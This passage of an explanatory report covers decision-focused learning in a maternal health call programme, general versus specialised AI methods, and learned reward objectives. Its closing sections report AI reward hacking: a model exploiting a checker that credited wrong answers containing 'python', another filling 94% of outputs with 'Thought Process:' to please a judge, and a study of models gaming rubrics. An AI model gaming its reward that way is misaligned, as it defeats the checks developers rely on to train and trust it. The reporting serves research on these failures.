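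The predictions provide the best evidence that tailoring worked as intended. After the trial, the researchers estimated each mother's true probabilities from what she had done.

| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all mothers | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, mothers with the highest true indices | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Share of chosen mothers who belonged at the top | 41% | 22% |

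The decision-focused model was worse overall but slightly better for the mothers who mattered most to the decision. It also divided mothers into two clear groups, those likely to benefit and those unlikely to, while the two-stage model spread them around a single peak.

In simulations, the advantage of decision-focused learning was largest with the least data and shrank as data accumulated. This need not contradict the result of Hu, Kallus and Mao, which assumes that the model can represent the truth and concerns how quickly the remaining loss shrinks. A small network trained on sparse records may be far from that situation. Only 3% of the weekly records in the trial's training data followed a call, so neither method had much evidence about the effects of calls.

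Tailoring also made the model specific to the number of calls available. In a simulation with 20 calls a week, models trained for a different number did up to 6% worse. The loss is small, but to avoid it the charity would have to retrain the model whenever its staffing changed.

### Why did two-stage learning do so much better in 2021?

The 10% figure for two-stage learning looks strange next to the results of an earlier trial. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) divided 23,003 mothers into three groups, which received calls chosen by two-stage learning, calls in order of enrolment, or no calls.

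| | 2021 trial | 2022 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers in each group | about 7,668 | 3,000 |
| Calls per week in each group that received them | 225 | 300 |
| Weeks of calls, and weeks measured | 7 and 7 | 6 and 10 |
| Drops without calls | 1,944 | 1,765 |
| Prevented by calls in order of enrolment | 101 (5%) | – |
| Prevented by two-stage learning | 622 (32%) | 181 (10%) |
| Prevented by decision-focused learning | – | 560 (31%) |

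Two-stage learning did as well in 2021 as decision-focused learning did a year later. Several differences between the trials could explain this. Staff called about 3% of a group each week in 2021, compared with 10% in 2022, and with fewer calls per mother, a planner can keep to those most likely to respond. Each two-stage call prevented about 0.39 drops in 2021 and 0.10 in 2022, while each decision-focused call prevented 0.31 in 2022. The 2021 two-stage model also sorted mothers into 40 clusters with similar listening habits and estimated the effect of calls for each cluster, while the 2022 version used a neural network to predict each mother's probabilities separately. Pooling mothers could help when there are few records of calls, so some of the decision-focused method's lead in 2022 may come from being compared with a weaker two-stage model.

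Chance could also explain much of the difference. If we take the reported p-values at face value, the three 95% intervals overlap widely. The interval for two-stage learning is about 1% to 63% in 2021 and −18% to 39% in 2022, and the interval for decision-focused learning is about 4% to 59%.

Trials of this kind are noisy even with thousands of people. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, give two reasons. First, whether one mother gets a call depends on who else is in her group, so outcomes within a group aren't independent. Second, many mothers would get the same treatment under any policy, so variation in their outcomes adds noise to the averages without helping to compare the policies. In 2021, for example, about 80% of the mothers in the two-stage group never received a call from the scheme.

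Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, deal with both problems. They compare only the mothers a policy selected with the mothers it would have selected in the group that received no calls. They prove that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples for a single round of calls, and find that they are usually less than half as wide as before. They also extend the method to repeated rounds and reanalyse the 2022 trial, confirming its conclusions. The reanalysis matters because the original researchers had no proof that their tests were valid, and they note an erratum to the significance results in their paper. However, the two teams overlap, so a new trial by other researchers would be stronger support.

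### From listening to health

Listening is only useful if it changes what mothers know or do. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 34,453 mothers, in three cohorts, to decision-focused calls or no calls. Interviewers later asked mothers about their own and their babies' health, without knowing which group each mother was in. According to Verma and colleagues' history, the interviewers phoned 3,024 mothers, 2,555 calls were answered, and 1,554 mothers (51% of those phoned) completed the interview.

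| First two cohorts | No calls | Decision-focused calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They tabulate 22 questions for these cohorts, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls had no effect. A standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three results meets. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its mothers already listening more.

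The birth weight score measures whether mothers reported a baby of healthy weight, because an answer counted as correct if the weight was 2.5 kilograms or more, the usual dividing line for low birth weight. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the result as better knowledge, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. More babies of healthy weight would be a more important benefit than better knowledge, but one result among 22 is weak evidence that the calls caused it.

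The comparison may also be biased in favour of the calls. The researchers kept only those mothers in the called group who had picked up the health worker's call, and matched them by Whittle index with mothers in the other group, who had not been screened this way. People who answer calls from a health programme may be more likely to take their pills anyway. The study also had no two-stage group, so it can't show whether decision-focused learning improves health more than accurate prediction does.

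### Tailored to the wrong objective

Decision-focused learning makes a model better at serving the objective its designers chose, so it can't help if that objective is wrong. ARMMAN's planners counted each week of listening as 1, whichever mother listened. The charity's staff told Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, 2024) that the system therefore gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. Mothers at low risk often have other sources of help, so persuading them to listen achieves less.

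The charity ARMMAN scores each mother's risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. Although none of these is a medical measurement, ARMMAN had found that the score correlates strongly with later health. Its staff wanted more calls to go to mothers with high scores, but they didn't know what numbers to put in the reward function to bring that about.

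One fix is to reward listening only among high-risk mothers. Jain and colleagues simulated this by giving each low-risk mother the same reward of 0.3 whether or not she listened, so that calling her added nothing to the total reward. The calls moved to high-risk mothers, but 388 of the 597 had no chance of receiving one. A planner that maximises total listening keeps selecting the mothers who respond best, and this reward does nothing to spread the calls more widely.

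Jain and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning instead. Ordinarily this requires demonstrations, and no expert can plan ten weeks of calls for 2,127 mothers by hand. Their method, WHIRL, starts from a single instruction about groups, such as "move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to 2 and 3". It then works in three steps:

1. Take the record of past calls and, week by week, reassign calls from mothers in the first group to mothers in the second, choosing at random within each.
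2. Treat the edited record as if an expert had made those calls.
3. Adjust each mother's reward in each state until a planner using the Whittle index would probably have made the same calls.

Standard methods such as maximum entropy IRL treat all the mothers as one large decision problem. Each extra mother doubles the number of states, and these methods became unusable beyond six mothers. WHIRL handles each mother's index separately, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of mothers.

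In simulations of the next ten weeks with 71 calls a week, the learned rewards shifted calls towards mothers at high risk and left only 7 of the 597 mothers with no chance of a call. Listening rose among high-risk mothers and fell among some of the others, as the staff had intended. But the effects on listening were often small. When the instruction limited the shift to 30 calls a week, high-risk mothers received 18% more calls but listened only 0.3% more.

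The comparison with the handmade reward also depends on what the staff meant. Their instruction didn't mention spreading calls evenly within the high-risk group. Step 1 produced the even spread by picking mothers at random, because the instruction gives no reason to prefer one to another. If the staff cared only about total listening among high-risk mothers, concentrating calls on those who respond best might have been right. Jain and colleagues say an even spread was part of the goal, but another charity could give the same instruction and mean something different.

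For this reason, the most useful part of the system may be the final check. Before new rewards take effect, a manager sees a simulation of who would gain and lose calls, and can reject the plan or change the instruction. She only has to decide whether she would be content with the resulting calls, not whether a reward of 0.3 is right for a particular mother. But the simulation uses the same estimated probabilities as the planner, so it would repeat any mistakes in them. Nobody had yet tested the learned rewards on real calls.

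## How should effort be divided between general and specialised methods?

ARMMAN's researchers built a model for one decision in one phone programme. Another charity with the same budget might buy access to a general model, accept that it suits the task less well, and have its engineers work on something else. A general method serves many tasks with little change for each, while a specialised method has data, features, a loss function or a procedure designed for one task. Tailoring usually helps at first, but it is harder to judge whether it is worth the effort when others keep paying to improve general methods.

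### No free lunch

Two theorems from the 1990s seem to show that effort should go to specialised methods. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that any two methods for learning a rule from examples have the same expected error rate on inputs outside the examples, if we average over every rule that fits the examples and give each the same weight. The result holds when there are finitely many possible inputs, the examples contain no errors, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

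Suppose a driver chooses between a toll road and a free road based on whether the weather is dry, wet or snowy. Eight rules could describe her choices. An analyst has seen her take the toll road in dry and wet weather, which leaves two rules, one for each choice in snow. Either prediction for snow is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so a method that continues the pattern does no better, averaged over the two rules, than one that reverses it.

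Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search in 1997. Let $f$ assign one of finitely many values to each of finitely many options. An algorithm $a$ tries $m$ different options, and can use the values it has already found to choose the next one. Let $d_m$ be a list of $m$ values in the order of finding them. For any two algorithms and any such list,

$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2),$$

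where the sum covers every possible $f$. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. A search that moves towards better options does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

But hardly any of the problems in this average resemble ones that people have. Suppose the driver's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a trip. These facts can combine in about a million ways, so there are more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible rules. Computer programs of up to 10,000 bits can express fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ of them. Almost every rule in the average has no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, so seeing her choice in all but one of the combinations would not help predict the last one.

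Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search methods perform equally well on average over a smaller set of equally weighted problems only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Real problems rarely meet this condition. A journey that starts at 8:01 takes about as long as one that starts at 8:00, and shuffling the travel times among the minutes of the day would produce a pattern unlike that of any real road.

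The theorems show that no method can work without assumptions. A general method relies on regularities that many tasks share, and a specialised one adds assumptions about a single task. How much the extra assumptions help is an empirical question.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, the methods that make use of growing computing power have eventually won by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. A researcher who treats her computing power as fixed can improve a system mainly by adding human knowledge, but much more computing power becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project".

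In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but argues that it later stops helping and can hold progress back, because it makes a system too complicated to benefit from more computation.

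The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in "A Better Lesson", that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. For example, people designed the structure of the networks that won in computer vision so that they process an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton had mentioned this structure himself, so the two disagree partly about how much built-in knowledge a method can contain and still count as general.

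Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected that Sutton had said too little about data. Because the rules of Go are known, a computer with more processing power can generate more data by playing itself, but more computation can't produce more records of what mothers do after a health worker phones them. When data are scarce, researchers have to rely more on assumptions.

Other reactions were also mixed, as *The Bittersweet Lesson* notes. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints Sutton's essay and agrees that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks what range of problems this holds for. Sutton's examples can't settle that question, because they mostly come from tasks where success was easy to score and researchers could collect or generate plenty of data.

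### Two systems for programming contests

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its o1 was a language model that had learned, by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, OpenAI gave a version called o1-ioi more training on programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

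1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs for each subtask, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier contests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtask. When one subtask is solved, use its solution to reject programs for any larger subtask that includes it.

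The next model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and did not use this procedure. OpenAI tested all the systems by simulating contests from CodeForces, a competition website, that were held after the models' training data ended.

| System | Rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
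| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, and just over half of that came from the simple filter in the third row. The more general successor scored 510 points higher than the specialised system.

At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same rules as the pupils, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing its 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362 without selection, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It could therefore write enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure left too many of them out of the 50 submissions. o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem.

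The researchers noticed that o3 often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of its faster program. It had learned by itself some of what the engineers designed by hand.

The conditions weren't identical. OpenAI ran o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, using a later version than the one in the table, with newer training data. It reports that the training data ended before the contest and that a search found no sign of the problems in that data. OpenAI still used a selection rule for o3, but a much simpler one. Out of 1,024 programs, it submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

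A bigger limitation is that o3's training also used much more computation, so the comparison doesn't show which approach makes better use of the same resources. OpenAI gives no score for o3 with the hand-designed procedure, which might have raised its result further. The evidence suggests that one generation of general progress improved results more than the procedure did, and made the procedure unnecessary for reaching gold.

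Similar procedures have remained useful for other models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, also generate many programs, group them by behaviour, rank the groups and submit from each in turn. With this procedure, gpt-oss-120b became the first publicly downloadable model to reach gold medal level on the 2025 contest. In September 2026, developers were still specialising. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains models on contest problems and then has them repeatedly revise their programs, and it reports tests on the 2025 and 2026 contests.

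A procedure that works with any model can be reused on the next one, so it may outlast a system that has to be rebuilt for each new model. Specialised work can also contribute to general models, as when DeepSeek trains one student model on the outputs of many specialists.

### Mathematics and computer science

In mathematics too, a general model overtook specialised systems within about a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, built for formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, built for geometry, together reached silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In July 2025, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold medal standard working in ordinary language. Google had given it extra training on mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions, so it was not a purely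 general system.

By late 2026 a general model could supply the main ideas for a major research result. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to find one in time proportional to the number of links if the algorithm could make random choices, but for decades nobody knew how to do it without randomness. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026). According to Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

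This result shows that a very specific problem no longer needs a specialised system. It doesn't show that a general model was the most efficient choice, because nobody gave a specialised system the same problem and computing budget. The people contributed specialised knowledge at the end, when they checked the proof.

Proofs and contest programs also have clear objectives before work starts, and nobody has to find out what a particular person wants. A system that recommends books has to find out what each reader wants, and better reasoning can't fully replace information about the reader.

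### Reviews against clicks

The standard specialised method for recommendations is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. One version, matrix factorisation, learns a list of numbers $p_u$ for each user $u$ and a list $q_i$ for each item $i$, and predicts the user's score for the item as $p_u\cdot q_i$. The method can learn that two novels appeal to the same readers without any information about their contents.

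*A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compares a collaborative filter with a general language model on six large datasets, three from Amazon and three from the book site Goodreads. GPT-5 received item descriptions and a user's past reviews, with no training on the task. The collaborative filter learned from recorded interactions between users and items. For each amount of data, the researchers tuned 154 versions of the filter and kept the best.

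They scored the top ten recommendations using NDCG, which gives more credit for placing a correct item higher. If only one item is correct, it scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh.

The collaborative filter needed about a million training interactions to match GPT-5. It caught up at between 0.8 and 10 million interactions on Amazon and between 0.3 and 1 million on Goodreads. These totals cover all users, so the paper's title doesn't mean that one reader's review is worth a million of her own clicks. A new bookshop might take years to collect a million interactions, while a large one may already have far more than ten million, so the better method can differ between businesses.

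Cruz and colleagues explain the result with the economist Kelvin Lancaster's idea that a good is a bundle of characteristics. Someone who buys a long historical novel might have wanted the length, the history or a present for her father. If she writes that the history was wonderful but the book was too long, each remark applies to thousands of other books. To test this, the researchers had language models turn the text into thousands of item characteristics and each user's stated preferences over them. These features predicted choices as well as the original text did. This resembles the earlier finding that chatbot users' written comments about length were more informative than their ratings of broad priorities.

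However, this comparison varied both the method and the data. GPT-5 had reviews and the filter had interactions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each. GPT-5 could also draw on what it had learned about the items in its original training, which may have included discussions of well-known books or even some of the reviews. A cleaner experiment would test both methods with reviews alone, interactions alone, and the two together.

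Other studies cover parts of that experiment. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) kept the language model fixed and added reviews of specific items. This cut the typical error in OpenAI o3's predicted ratings by 13% on one dataset. Reviews also helped more than a general description of the person's tastes. So the text contributes a good deal even when the method stays the same.

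Agah (2026), in *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, took roughly the reverse approach, using records of what people had watched on a streaming platform. One method combined each person's history into a numerical profile, and the other had a language model summarise it in words. The numerical profiles gave better recommendations for people with settled habits, about four fifths of users, while the written summaries were better for people moving on to something unlike what they had watched before. The language model therefore had no general advantage without reviews to read. Together the two studies suggest that much of GPT-5's success came from the reviews, though a general model made them easy to use.

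A platform that has both text and interaction data can use them together. Cruz and colleagues found that combining the two outperformed any single model, and *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), an earlier workshop paper by three of them, found that even simple combinations did best.

The gain from adding a general method can be small where the specialised system is already strong. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes the taste profiles that Spotify writes in ordinary language for millions of listeners. Adding them to the numerical profiles improved one measure of accuracy by 0.6% for predicting future tracks and another by 2.2% for ranking search results. Listeners also benefit because they can read their profiles and ask for changes, although the system has trouble with requests about what to leave out.

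### Where specialised systems still win

Early language-based recommenders made poor use of additional data. In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (2024), one language model summarised a user's ratings and another made predictions from the summary. This method was competitive when there was little data but, unlike matrix factorisation, did not improve with more. A summary of a few sentences cannot include all the details of what someone watched and when.

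Specialised recommenders have been much better than language models at predicting clicks and purchases. *Can LLMs Recommend as well as Modern RecSys*, an undated review from the advertising company Criteo, reports that language models' ranking accuracy on past data was 15–60% below that of the best specialised recommenders. Criteo's business depends on such recommenders, and the figures cover older language models, so today's gap may be smaller. But one reason for the gap remains: specialised recommenders learn from identifiers for millions of users, products and advertisements. These identifiers mean nothing in ordinary language, and only the platform has the records that show what each one predicts.

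Google Maps has the same kind of advantage over a general model, which could reason perfectly about roads and still lack the information that the gate in Nottingham is never closed.

Specialised systems also need less computation to run. Suppose a film service describes each user and film with 100 numbers. Scoring a million films for one user then takes 100 million multiplications. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about ten times as many multiplications to process a single word. The service can reduce the computation by using a language model once to describe each film, then ranking the films with a small specialised model. The features that Cruz and colleagues extracted from text would suit this arrangement.

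Agah found that written profiles also favoured popular titles, so the platform recommended much less of its catalogue and fewer unfamiliar films, although each list was slightly more varied. A business that wants people to discover obscure films would have to correct for this, and measuring average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### How long does a specialised gain last?

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a specialised system scores 10 points higher on a task than today's general model, and general models improve by 1 point a month. If the specialised system stays as it is, its lead lasts ten months. The lead shrinks steadily from 10 points to nothing, so it averages 5 points, and the total benefit is $10\times 10/2 = 50$ point-months. In general, a gain of $g$ points against progress of $v$ points a month lasts $g/v$ months and is worth

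$$\frac{g^2}{2v}$$

point-months. A gain of 20 points would last twice as long and be worth four times as much.

Delays reduce the benefit of a specialised system for the same reason. If the system takes four months to build, the general model gains 4 points before the system launches. The lead then starts at 6 points, lasts six months and adds up to 18 point-months. By contrast, a procedure that adds 10 points to every new general model keeps its full lead, which adds up to 100 point-months over the same ten months. This is a good reason to prefer tailoring that can be reused from one model to the next, such as a private dataset or a set of tests.

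General progress improves performance on many tasks at once. Suppose the team could instead raise a general model's score by half a point on each of 200 equally important tasks. That would immediately add 100 points in total, ten times the specialised gain. A company that develops general models may have this choice. A charity doesn't, because it can't noticeably speed up general progress and will receive the monthly point whatever it does. It only has to decide whether 50 point-months on its own task are worth the cost. General work can therefore be the better choice for one organisation and specialised work for another, even when the numbers are the same.

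An organisation can estimate $v$ by keeping a private set of test cases and trying each new general model on them. This rate may differ greatly from the rate on public benchmarks. If progress on choosing which mothers to call depends on records that only the charity has, general models might improve by 0.1 points a month, and at that rate a 10-point lead would last more than eight years.

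## Should one learned objective serve every task?

A developer who decides to build one general model still has to choose its training objective. The developer could use one score for medical advice, computer code and birthday poems, or a separate score for each task or even each user. These options differ a good deal in what people have to supply.

| Objective | What people supply |
|---|---|
| One shared reward model | Tens of thousands of comparisons between answers, which then serve every task |
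| A general language model as judge | Instructions for judging, and some human ratings to test the judge against |
| A rubric | A list of criteria for each question or type of task |
| A program that checks the answer | An answer key or a set of tests for each problem |
| A reward fitted to one person | Comparisons or other writing from each user |

Good rubrics take more work than their length suggests. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people independently wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. A language model can write such a list in seconds, but judges using the models' lists picked the better of two answers much less often, by 27 percentage points. The models restated explicit instructions well and tended to miss unstated ones. (A walking tour for elderly people, for example,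 needs rest stops.)

### What a program can check

Once someone has written the answer key, a program can check answers against it with almost no compute. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) gives three conditions for relying on such a program: it must run correctly, its tests must represent the task, and the model in training must not be able to tamper with it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that programs and language models tend to make opposite mistakes when they check answers. A program that compares answers with a key errs mostly by rejecting correct ones, for example because "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". On one set of maths problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same kind of problem rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong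 ones. Tests for computer code also err more by accepting wrong solutions. An automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of software problems.

Let $\rho_+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$, so the difference that training can learn from is

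$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

This is about 0.90 for the program above and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, training still pushes in the right direction whenever $J$ is positive, only more slowly. In one experiment researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. (A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%.)

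Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In an experiment on simple arithmetic, a model trained with a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another case, the judge was a language model that tended to approve any answer with a thoughtful-sounding opening. After a second model was trained against this judge, 94% of the second model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". So $J$ is a poor guide to safety once a model can find a pattern in the errors.

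### One taste or many

An answer key cannot show whether an explanation suits its reader. Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can judge this in *RMGAP*. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that only that answer suited. For example, one answer about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and another suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

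Qwen3-235B, a large general model, scored highest of 24 reward models and judges. It ranked all four answers at once and picked the right one 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the prompt contained the user's preference. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, it gave the same ranking for all three versions in only 16% of cases. A small purpose-trained reward model from the Skywork family was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and gave the same ranking 58% of the time.

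Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of them. The largest models tested date from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

Reward models score much higher on benchmarks that assume one shared preference. Another Skywork model ordered 68% of *RMGAP*'s pairs correctly, but *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 90.3% on three general benchmarks. In those benchmarks, the rejected answer is usually simply worse, perhaps because a weaker model wrote it or someone inserted an error. A scorer that ranks answers the same way for every reader could get every pair right.

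In *RMGAP*, each of the four answers is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A scorer that ignores the preference, however well it judges general quality, picks the same answer for all four prompts, so it is right exactly 25% of the time. It also orders exactly half of the pairs correctly, because answer A should rank above answer B for A's prompt and below it for B's.

A single learned objective can help even when the right answer depends on who asked. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired 2,830 users' questions with two answers each, one that meets criteria specific to the person who asked and one that avoids them. Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly for 72–76% of questions, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between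 personal and general preferences. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to her supervisor, which most readers would also consider good advice. A difference in the answers' general quality probably contributed too, since human raters gave those that met the personal criteria 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's own criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. This was an easy test, because the same model had written the chosen answers to meet those criteria. Still, the result suggests a general judge can apply a personal standard when given one. Most judges became less accurate when given the user's past posts directly. Turning the posts into criteria first restored their accuracy and often improved it.

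A high score on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good training signal. Ma and colleagues also used six reward models to choose among 16 answers and to train a small language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both uses. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better language models.

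### Fitting a reward to one person

A separate reward for each user would account for varied tastes, but it is hard to learn because one person supplies few comparisons. Suppose users differ in how much they like worked examples, and their weights on this feature have a standard deviation of 0.5 in units of the logit noise. In each comparison, one answer has an example and the other doesn't. A logit choice with probability $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, so $n$ comparisons estimate a user's weight with an error variance of at least about $4/n$. Using the average weight across users instead gives an error variance of $0.5^2=0.25$. A user's own data therefore give a better estimate than the average only after about 16 comparisons, even though every pair was chosen to reveal this single feature.

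The best estimate mixes the two, giving her own data a weight of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4/n}.$$

After four comparisons, this is 20%. Methods for personal rewards therefore share information across users. *PerSPL* (2026) also adds a pool of unrated answers and assigns them provisional labels for each user.

A common design condenses a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, $z$, and scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $r(x,y,z)$. Training favours accurate predictions but penalises $z$ for carrying information about the user, to prevent overfitting. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that with sparse data the reward model can learn to ignore $z$, which gives every user the same reward function even though the system still looks personalised.

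In their hardest test, each simulated user cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The collapsed model predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, and an ordinary shared reward model predicted 57.4%. Kim and Kim's fix pairs each user with an invented opposite who makes every choice the other way round. It trains the system to reverse the sign of the average $z$ for the opposite. A system that ignored the choices couldn't do this, because it would give both users the same $z$. The fix raised accuracy to 62.2%. Real users may be harder to predict, since the simulated users' choices followed ratings from GPT-4.

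A better general model is also easy to mistake for a personal one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a simple control that predicts a user's choices with a reward fitted to someone else picked at random. Only the improvement from using the user's own reward instead counts as personalisation.

Comparisons may not be the best data to ask users for. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranking model that used only a profile of the user's content matched the strongest personal reward model on three datasets of reviews, without any labelled comparisons from that user. The measure was overlap with a reference text, a crude stand-in for satisfaction.

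### Learning rubrics from comparisons

Sun and colleagues use pooled comparisons to learn criteria, then select different ones for each prompt. They started from about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model proposes criteria that separate the better answer from the worse one in each pair. After merging duplicates, this gives a bank of about a thousand.
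2. A judge compares the two answers on each criterion $i$ and gives a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25, positive if the first answer does better.
3. A small network learns which criteria matter for a prompt, $\alpha_i(x)$, along with an overall weight $w_i$ for each criterion. The total margin is
$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i.$$
Training raises $F$ for the better answers, using the same loss as Bradley-Terry training.
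4. The method finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes plausible but inferior answers to those prompts, and the method derives new criteria from them, drops useless ones and repeats.

Suppose a prompt asks for a reply of under 50 words. If the learned weight $\alpha_i w_i$ is 0.8 for keeping to the requested length and 0.3 for completeness, a short answer that is clearly better on length and clearly worse on completeness has a margin of $1.25\times(0.8-0.3)$, or 0.625. For a prompt without a limit, the network could set the weight on length to zero.

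To score new answers, the method picks six criteria per prompt before seeing the answers. On *RubricBench* it chose correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% with human-written rubrics and 59.0% when the judge wrote its own. The table shows results on the general benchmarks, with the same judge in the last three rows.

| Scoring method | Precise instructions | Safety | Average of 12 scores |
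|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 64.1 | 96.7 | 90.3 |
| General judge, no rubric | 67.5 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Rubric written by the judge | 70.2 | 84.4 | 78.5 |
| Learned rubrics | 81.9 | 72.4 | 87.2 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss on safety to Skywork's dedicated safety data. That explains why Skywork did well, but not why the learned rubrics made the general judge about 11 points worse than it was with no rubric. A likely reason is that the comparisons covered general questions, code, languages and science, but had no separate category for safety. When the judge followed six criteria learned from those comparisons, it may have stopped using some of what it had already learned about dangerous answers.

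The bank also worked with four judges other than the one used to help build it, and its scores on *RubricBench* ranged from 77% to 82%. A developer could therefore keep the bank when replacing the judge. But Sun and colleagues tested only whether judges using the rubrics pick the better answer, and did not train a language model on them.

### How models game rubrics

Training on a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies it or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by regrading answers with three stronger judges. When a weak judge supplied the reward for medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

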